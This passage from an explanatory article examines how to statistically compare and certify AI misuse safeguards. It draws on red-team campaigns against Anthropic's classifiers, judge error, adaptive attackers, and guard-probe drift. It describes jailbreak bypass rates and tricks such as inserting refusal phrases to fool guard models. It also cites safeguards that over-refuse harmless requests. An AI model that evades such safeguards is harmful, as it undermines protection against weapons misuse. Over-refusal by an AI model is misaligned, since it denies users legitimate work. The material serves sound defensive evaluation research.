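Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest such campaigns in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their employer, Anthropic, paid outside red-teamers to attack four successive classifier systems. The first checked the user's prompt and the model's response separately. The second used an "exchange classifier" that checked the response together with the prompt. The third put a small classifier in front of a larger one, which checked only what the small one had flagged. The fourth, for production use, replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations.

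All four campaigns used eight target requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A response counted as a success if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give. Language models judged this using a checklist for each request. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight requests counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost |
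| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% |

The campaign against the production system took an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight requests. Red-teamers had found four such attacks against the oldest system and one against the exchange classifier.

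Together, the four campaigns used 1.69 million queries, more than equal allocation needs for the running example's 200 cells, but they don't establish which of the four systems is the strongest. The newest system received 22% of the queries in the campaigns against it and the oldest system. If the two systems were equally strong and every query was an independent trial, which is a generous assumption, the newest would get at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the production system and the two-stage system is weaker still, with a corresponding probability of 51%. By the standard that Kaur used for comparisons, detecting a halving of the rate from 0.009 per 1,000 would take about 4.2 million queries per system.

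The queries weren't independent, since they averaged 114 per hour of work and many must have been small variations on earlier ones. The number of red-teamers isn't public, but suppose, for illustration, that the 1,736 hours consisted of 43 separate efforts of 40 hours each, one of which succeeded. The chance that another such effort would find a high-risk vulnerability could then be as high as 10.6%, with 95% confidence. For an attack that works on all eight requests, the limit would be 6.7%. Both limits are useful, but they are far higher than a rate of one success in 198,000 queries.

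The two-stage system's campaign shows why the trial unit matters. None of its 569,000 queries led to an attack that worked on all eight requests. If each query counted as a trial, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 190,000. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found such attacks with substantial effort and automated tools, so the clean result applied only to the people who took part and the methods they used.

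The rule for counting queries adds another uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other things. The filter is sensible, but its effect depends on the safeguard under test. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more users pass the 5% mark, the query count rises, and the number of vulnerabilities per query falls even if attackers find just as many.

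For the last two campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight requests, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave red-teamers the old requests and checklists for practice, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that worked on more requests. Some of these changes probably made the red team more effective, which would favor the newer systems in a comparison. But paying less for narrow attacks could have discouraged people from submitting them. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. But it had only one discovery, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one.

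The campaigns provide even less evidence about individual categories. They did not target fraud or self-harm, and the published results don't break the weapons requests down by type. An attack counted only if it succeeded on six of the eight requests, so the totals might not include an attack that got full answers to every biological question and nothing else. To certify each type of weapon separately, a developer would need the results for each request and a definition of failure that applies to one type at a time.

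In the same research, Cunningham and colleagues ran something closer to a fixed test of safeguards by replaying about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges on several classifiers. All the exchanges came from people whose work had never been used as training data. The best single probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, close to that of a classifier that uses much more compute, and the two combined did better than either alone. If the exchanges were independent, the 1.4% would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. However, the researchers chose the weights for the combinations using the same data they scored them on, which makes the combined scores look somewhat too good. The recorded attackers also weren't responding to the new classifiers.

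Even so, Anthropic had a good reason to choose the production system. It used about one fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and nothing in the campaigns suggested that it was less robust. This evidence supports the choice, but it doesn't show that the production system is the most robust of the four.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

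Clymer and colleagues measure the attacker's time rather than counting vulnerabilities, because a developer can't judge from a count whether a safeguard is good enough. Their safety case aims to show that risk stays below a threshold. Each red-teamer works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many have been answered after each hour of effort. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results. The developer then combines the red-teamers' curves and extrapolates them to estimate E(r), the time an attacker has to spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

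The next step estimates how many people would give up. Let a be the number of serious attempts per year by novices to cause a certain large-scale harm, D the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of the time they are willing to invest, and S(t) the probability of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

R = a · D · ∫ S(t) f(t) dt.

Experts estimate S twice, once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the unprotected model. The developer then shifts the second curve to the right to get the curve for the protected model. A novice who makes Q requests per day to the unprotected model takes r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same r requests take r/Q + E(r) days and lead to the same probability of success. The added risk is R with the protected model minus R without any model, and the developer compares it with her threshold.

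Suppose, as an invented example, that novices make ten attempts a year. Each novice needs answers to 30 requests, which take 60 days to get from an unprotected model and give him a 10% chance of success. If 40% of novices persist for 60 days, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. A safeguard that takes 90 days to evade raises the total to 150 days. If only 5% persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.05. If it would have been 0.02 without any model, the added risk is 0.03 successes a year, and the safeguard passes if the developer's threshold is 0.04.

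A new jailbreak could change this quickly. If it cut the evasion time from 90 days to 30, and 20% of novices would persist for the resulting 90 days, the added risk would rise to 0.18. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, with a commitment to fix or restrict the model within a month if the estimate approaches the threshold. In their simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a jailbreak defeated the safeguards entirely. They note that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days to cause.

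An attack that works on every request is especially damaging in this model, because the attacker has to find it only once. The single high-risk attack on Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find. Adding 30 hours to a 60-day project would deter almost nobody. Most of the protection would come from how few people can find such an attack, and that protection would disappear if one of them published it.

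The amount of evidence in this approach depends more on the number of red-teamers than on the number of queries. If ten people test a safeguard, an equally skilled attacker has a one in eleven chance of being faster than all of them. A developer would need 59 testers to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such attackers would beat the fastest tester. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for. The number of attempts per year and the novices' patience are harder to test and come from expert judgment. The model also assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without changing what they ask for. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious.

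The result is whether a safeguard meets a risk threshold, not how it ranks against others. Suppose a second safeguard in the invented example added 120 days instead of 90, and only 3% of novices would persist for the full 180 days. The added risk would be 0.01 successes a year instead of 0.03. The second safeguard is better, but both pass at a threshold of 0.04 and both fail at 0.005.

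## Assumptions that real red-teaming violates

Ranking safeguards, or comparing one with a risk threshold, relies on assumptions about how the test worked. Earlier sections covered two that can fail: that there is a pattern across categories, and that adaptive sampling doesn't bias the observed rates. The assumptions below are more basic, because even equal allocation depends on them.

### Prompts come in families

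Hoeffding's inequality and the zero-failure formula both assume that results are independent. Testers usually violate this assumption because they start from a modest number of templates and vary the wording. A safeguard that fails on one prompt is then more likely to fail on others from the same template.

Suppose that prompts come in families of m (here a number of prompts, not a category), and that any two results from the same family have a correlation of ρ. If one result has a variance of v, the total for a family has a variance of mv from the individual results plus m(m − 1)ρv from their tendency to vary together. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance of m independent results. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of queries by it gives the effective sample size:

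n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Kaur calculates that families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one. In the running example, 7,190 queries in a cell would provide as much information as about 2,115 independent queries. To make up for this, the developer would need about 24,400 queries per cell, which raises the total from 1.44 million to 4.9 million.

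Adding prompts to the same families soon stops helping. With F families, the effective sample size cannot exceed F/ρ, however many prompts each family contains. A hundred templates with a ρ of 0.1 are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent queries if the developer wants her claim to cover attacks beyond those templates.

For tests with no failures, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. Under this model, with the same ρ of 0.1, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% has a 23% chance of getting through 12 families of 25 prompts without a failure, compared with 5% for 300 independent prompts. Bringing the chance back down to 5% takes 25 families, or 625 queries.

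Several responses to one prompt also form a family. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. On four prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, that number could be anywhere from four to 20.

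The best fix is to write more families instead of more prompts per family. If the tester draws 7,190 families at random and uses one prompt from each, her results are independent and the original calculation holds. If she can't get that many families, she should estimate ρ from her results and publish it with the family sizes. Kaur found that none of nine public documents on frontier models reported how strongly results depended on one another.

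### Test prompts and real attacks

Even independent prompts only test a safeguard against the population they come from. Kaur used two similarity measures to compare the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure used the words in each prompt, and the other a neural network's representation of the whole prompt. On both measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

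This is weak evidence against the test sets, as Kaur acknowledges, because the real queries are samples of ordinary use and a good set of attacks should look different. The comparison doesn't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. But there are other reasons to doubt that results carry over. *CorrectGuard* (2026), on monitoring deployed safeguards, cites several studies in which performance varied substantially with the test set, the type of attack and the application.

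More queries can't correct for attacks that the test leaves out. If a tenth of real attacks use a method that the test never includes, a safeguard with a tested failure rate of 1% could have a real rate anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. If the test leaves out 5% of real attacks, those attacks alone could use up the 5-point tolerance for choosing between safeguards, since the chosen safeguard might fail on all of them and a rival on none.

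Test sets can also contain prompts that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote for a comparison of jailbreaks. One prompt in the adult content category is a request for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

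If every safeguard lets the harmless prompts through, they only add noise to a comparison. With two such prompts in ten, the measured gap shrinks to 80% of the true gap, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many queries. The problem is worse if some safeguards block harmless prompts, because a safeguard that refuses to discuss dating apps then gets a lower attack success rate without preventing any harm.

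A developer can have experts check each prompt against the policy before the test and can draw prompts from attacks recorded on her own service. She can also report a separate rate for each style of attack, so anyone with better information about real attackers can reweight the results. Kaur considers a collection of real attacks more urgent than larger test sets.

### Judges make mistakes

Let a be the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful, and b the share of harmless responses that it also marks as harmful. If a safeguard's true attack success rate is p, Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the expected observed rate is

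a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p.

When the tester subtracts one safeguard's observed rate from another's, b cancels, and the measured gap is

(a − b) × (true gap).

The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so judge error multiplies that number by 1/(a − b)². The table shows this effect for the running example.

| Harmful responses marked (a) | Harmless responses marked (b) | Measured gap if the true gap is 5 points | Queries in all |
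| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 points | 1.44 million |
| 90% | 10% | 4.0 points | 2.25 million |
| 70% | 0% | 3.5 points | 2.93 million |
| 80% | 20% | 3.0 points | 3.99 million |
| 65% | 35% | 1.5 points | 16.0 million |

A judge who misses harm but never raises a false alarm requires slightly fewer queries than the table shows, because the misses lower the observed rates along with the gap between them, and lower rates vary less. With a statistical bound that accounts for variance, the 70% judge would require about 1.5 times as many queries as a perfect judge at true rates near 20%, instead of twice as many.

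Guard models can serve as safeguards or as judges, and some had very high error rates in recent tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 of them on 79,331 samples, and the best caught 84% of the harmful ones. In one *HazardAuditor* (2026) test on records of AI agents' actions, Qwen3-Guard raised no false alarms but caught only 10.8% of the harmful records. With that judge, a true gap of 5 points would look like about half a point, and the developer would need 86 times as many queries by the inverse-square rule.

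Sometimes a classifier makes errors only because its threshold is badly set. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small decision models on 125 attacks and 125 harmless prompts. One model, Tev1-4B, caught 70% of the attacks with no false alarms. Its scores ranked almost every attack above almost every harmless prompt, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. These models detected prompt injections and didn't judge responses, but a tester can check a judge's threshold in the same way.

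None of these figures comes from judging the output of a successful attack, which is probably harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, as summarized in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), compared judges with 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges did substantially worse when several features of the material changed together and when the meaning was ambiguous. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) inserted common refusal phrases into harmful responses and counted how often nine guard models changed their verdict to harmless. If such phrases mislead a guard model, an attack that makes the target model apologize before it complies could go uncounted, and the measured attack success rate would be too low.

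Judge error affects upper limits on the failure rate differently. If the judge catches 70% of harmful responses, showing that a safeguard fails on less than 1% of queries takes about 430 queries with no detected failure instead of 299, because the rate of detected failures has to be below 0.7%. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, even a perfect safeguard would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 queries without a flag, so a person would need to check every flagged response.

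#### Unequal errors

The formula for the measured gap assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every safeguard's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge marks as harmful 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. More queries would make the tester more confident in the 14-point gap, even though the true rates are equal.

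Such differences occur in practice. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that two judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, which rarely happened with other models. The rules for counting successes can have a similar effect. One method in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) counts any response as a success if it contains none of 37 refusal phrases, so a safeguard that refuses in unusual words would look weak. Another reads only the first 1,500 characters, so it would miss harm that comes later.

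If the tester knows a and b for each safeguard, she can correct the observed rate:

p = (observed rate − b) / (a − b).

However, she has to estimate a and b from human-labeled responses, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. At a true rate of 20%, with a at 90% and b at 10%, a one-point error in b shifts the corrected rate by one point, while the same error in a shifts it by a quarter of a point. Estimating b to within one point takes about 3,500 labeled harmless responses for each safeguard. If the judge's errors also vary between categories, she needs that many for each cell.

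An evaluation needs fewer human labels if it concentrates them where they can change the comparison. *SafeStart* (2026) measured how a cost-saving change to certain language models affects their safety, using the same 472 requests before and after the change. It counted the requests whose verdict flipped and checked the results with a second automated judge. Two people who didn't know which version had produced each response labeled 587 responses and agreed on 97.3% of them. For two of the models under one attack, these included both responses to every request whose verdict had flipped. Checking the flipped verdicts catches false differences between two versions, but it can overlook a real difference if the judge mistakenly gives both responses the same verdict.

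### Tests that differ in more than the safeguard

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the test has to measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). To meet the first condition, they recommend writing down a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and what the attacker knows and can do.

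That description should include the sampling settings and the number of attempts, which mattered in the earlier example of one response against 392. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' comparison scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. A developer who tested one safeguard at this setting and another at a less random one could mistake the effect of the setting for a difference in robustness.

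The instructions to the red team matter too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways. Some just ask the red-teamer to make the model behave badly, while others are hundreds of words long, with definitions, examples and rules.

To measure the effect, they took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. An automated attacker followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 attack prompts per version, refined the prompts with a standard method, and tried them on five open models. This gave 20,812 usable results.

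| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Examples of the target behavior | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Description of the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |

Results from instructions with and without examples differ by 7.3 points, more than the tolerance in the running example. If one team tested safeguard A with examples and another tested safeguard B without them, A could look clearly worse even if the two were equally good.

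But the examples may not be the cause. All versions of each original shared the same examples and definitions, so other differences between the five originals could explain part of these two effects. The evidence on level of detail is stronger because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately. Its average effect was only about 2 points. They also replicated the main patterns with a frontier model as the attacker, but nobody has yet shown that human red-teamers respond to instructions in the same way.

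Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters almost as much as the model. This is less of a concern for a developer who tests each harm category separately, because she wants to measure differences between kinds of harm. The relevant figure for her is the remaining variation between the five originals, a factor of 1.16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points at the success rates in this experiment. Two equally good safeguards tested with different instructions would then commonly look about 3 percentage points apart, however many queries the testers made.

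Using the same instructions for every safeguard removes most of this error, but an instruction can still suit one target better than another. Asking for physical harm in broad terms succeeded 13.9% of the time against GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded of the five models tested, while naming a more specific harm succeeded about 5% of the time. The average drop across all five models was much smaller. A developer can guard against the remaining error by writing several sets of instructions, using all of them on every safeguard, and publishing them with the results.

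Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* reports a similar pattern for automated tests in which one model, the auditor, questions another. Changing the judge affected absolute scores more than it affected the difference between two models tested the same way. Changing the auditor could alter how the two models compared. So using the same judge removes some errors from a comparison if its mistakes are similar for both models, but the choice of attacker can still affect the result.

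### Attackers adapt and safeguards change

Every rate in the K × M table depends on the attack used to measure it. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the share of unsafe responses across all the tested systems was 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them. An upper limit of 12% certified on the plain prompts would no longer have held once attackers used the jailbreaks.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds a safeguard's failure rate only for queries from the same source as those tested, but an attacker chooses each method after learning how the safeguard responded to the last one. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of known attacks, and someone finds a method that works 60% of the time. Once half of all attackers use it, the overall failure rate is 30.5%. The earlier queries put no limit on how well a new method can work or how quickly it will spread.

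*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested how well a finished guard for AI agents holds up when attackers adapt to it. It ran an automated attack on unguarded agents, then reran it on guarded ones with the same budget and three rounds of refinement against the guard. The success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy and data attacks, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on what the agent was supposed to do. The attacker had only three rounds and the same families of attack, so a more persistent one might do better.

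A developer can include several attacks in the certificate by treating each one as another set of cells. With ten attacks, the running example has 2,000 cells, and each needs 9,032 queries, for a total of 18.1 million. The certificate covers only those ten attacks. To cover other attacks, she needs regular testing by people who are free to invent new methods, with each campaign counted as one trial.

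#### Patches and updates

Safeguards also change during testing, since developers normally fix the failures that red-teamers find, and each fixed version is a new safeguard. If a patch blocks more exchanges and still blocks everything the old version did, earlier upper limits remain valid for the same attack. Retraining a classifier offers no such assurance, since it may fix one weakness and open another. Even a harmless patch can invalidate the claim that a particular safeguard is best, because the patch may have improved a rival.

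A safeguard built to fix observed failures needs to be tested on new prompts. If a safeguard fails three of 600 queries and passes all 600 after a patch, the developer still needs 598 new queries without a failure to claim a failure rate below 0.5%.

Repeated patching also gives a bad safeguard repeated chances to pass. If a developer tests ten successive versions on 299 fresh queries each, and every version fails on 1% of queries, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version completes its test without a failure. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the ten versions keeps that chance to at most 5%, but each version must then complete 528 queries without a failure.

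A safeguard's behavior can change even when nobody modifies the safeguard. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes after updates to the model whose activations they read. The researchers had set each probe's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the updates, ten of 18 probes in the main results flagged too many prompts, and one let too many through. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A standard measure of how well the probe separates harmful from harmless prompts barely changed, so a developer who monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

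In the same study, an attacker who controlled the update could shift the threshold's effect for one of three targeted harm categories without triggering two of the automatic checks. A check on labeled harmful prompts held out from each category detected the problem every time. A developer could run such a check after each update. If she knows the old rates precisely, 335 prompts in each of 20 categories (6,700 total) are enough to detect any change of more than 20 percentage points, with a 5% chance of error.

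*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a report on safeguards in commercial use, describes maintenance as continuous, with each version recorded as a reviewed change to a configuration file. These records let a developer state exactly which version a certificate covers, but no certificate covers behavior that changes after the test, whatever the cause.

### Failures hidden in a few inputs

The statistical limits in earlier sections all concern the probability of failure on a random query. A developer might want to make a stronger claim, for example that hardly any prompts can defeat the safeguard. Wu and colleagues prove that ordinary testing can't support such a claim, even for quite simple systems.

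They consider a system that takes strings of L bits as input, so there are 2^L possible inputs, and it either fails or doesn't fail on each. The tester may choose her queries in any way she likes, including adaptively. She wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within c. The theorem says that no method using T queries can do this with a success probability of two thirds for every system if

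T × (2c + 1) ≤ 2^L / 4.

The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on 2c + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. When the tester queries the faulty system, her chance of hitting a failing input is at most T(2c + 1)/2^L, which is at most a quarter. So at least three quarters of the time, she sees only harmless responses from both systems and has to give the same answer for both. The true numbers of failures are 0 and 2c + 1, so no single answer is within c of both. If a coin toss decides which system she gets, she is therefore wrong at least three eighths of the time.

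There are about 1.1 trillion possible prompts of five characters, or 40 bits. If 1,001 of them defeat the safeguard, a tester could make 274 million queries and still be unable to tell it reliably from one that never fails. Each additional bit of prompt length doubles that number of queries, and real prompts are thousands of bits long.

The result is consistent with the earlier limits. In this example, random five-character prompts would succeed less than once in a billion tries, so a certificate that the success rate is below 1% would be correct. But that rate applies only to people who try prompts at random. An attacker who learns one of the 1,001 prompts can use it every time.

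Even a very simple system can have such isolated failures. Wu and colleagues' faulty system only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. The result holds even when the number of queries far exceeds the length of a complete description of the system. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to neural networks but don't prove this.

Knowing how failures on different inputs are connected can help. Wu and colleagues mention parity functions, which check whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. If a system is known to compute some parity function but computes the wrong one, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random queries have a 99.9% chance of exposing the mistake. Nobody has found a comparable rule for safeguards. Until someone does, a developer can claim a low failure rate under a stated attack, but she can't claim that there are no failures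 unless she has a proof about the system's internal workings of the kind described earlier.

### A better score without a safer system

A developer may measure each safeguard's score perfectly and still choose a safeguard that makes her product less safe. This can happen if the score measures only one component of the product and the harm depends on all the components.

Imagine 100 attacks on a model that refuses 80 of them by itself. Input classifier A misses 10 of the attacks and input classifier B misses 15, so A has the better score. But all 10 of A's misses are among the 20 attacks the model would answer, while only 3 of B's are. The system therefore gives 10 harmful responses with A and 3 with B. With enough queries, a developer who compares the classifiers without the model would choose A with great confidence.

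*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) deals with a similar problem for AI agents that act through robots or simulated bodies. It measures harm prevention separately from the bypass rate, which is the share of dangerous episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. A bypass causes no harm if the agent fails to carry out the dangerous instruction, and harm can occur without a bypass if the guardrail intervenes too late.

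A safeguard can also score well by blocking too much. One that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero and wins every comparison in the K × M table. *Omni-UBench* (2026) found a milder case among models that check text, images and sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored a fairly high 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility, because it classified many harmless requests as harmful. Users who can't get ordinary work done may switch to a product with weaker protection, and the developer's test wouldn't measure the resulting harm.

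The developer can guard against this by setting a limit on false alarms and comparing only the safeguards that meet it. Estimating the false alarm rates of all ten safeguards to within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of error, takes about 30,000 harmless requests if she can run every safeguard on the same recorded exchanges. That adds about a fifth to the 143,800 exchanges she needs for the attacks.

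The surrounding software can also change the ranking. *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding* reports 62,808 results from six models in four deployment configurations. The same scaffold (the software that lets a model work as an agent) improved one model's score and worsened another's on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy isn't a harm category in the sense used here, but a safeguard's performance could depend on the scaffold in the same way.

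GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report whether their safeguards are adequate in each major deployment configuration, along with false alarm rates and results by type of biological risk. A developer who wants to certify the best safeguard in every configuration needs a separate full table of cells for each one. With four configurations, the running example would take 6.6 million queries under equal allocation.
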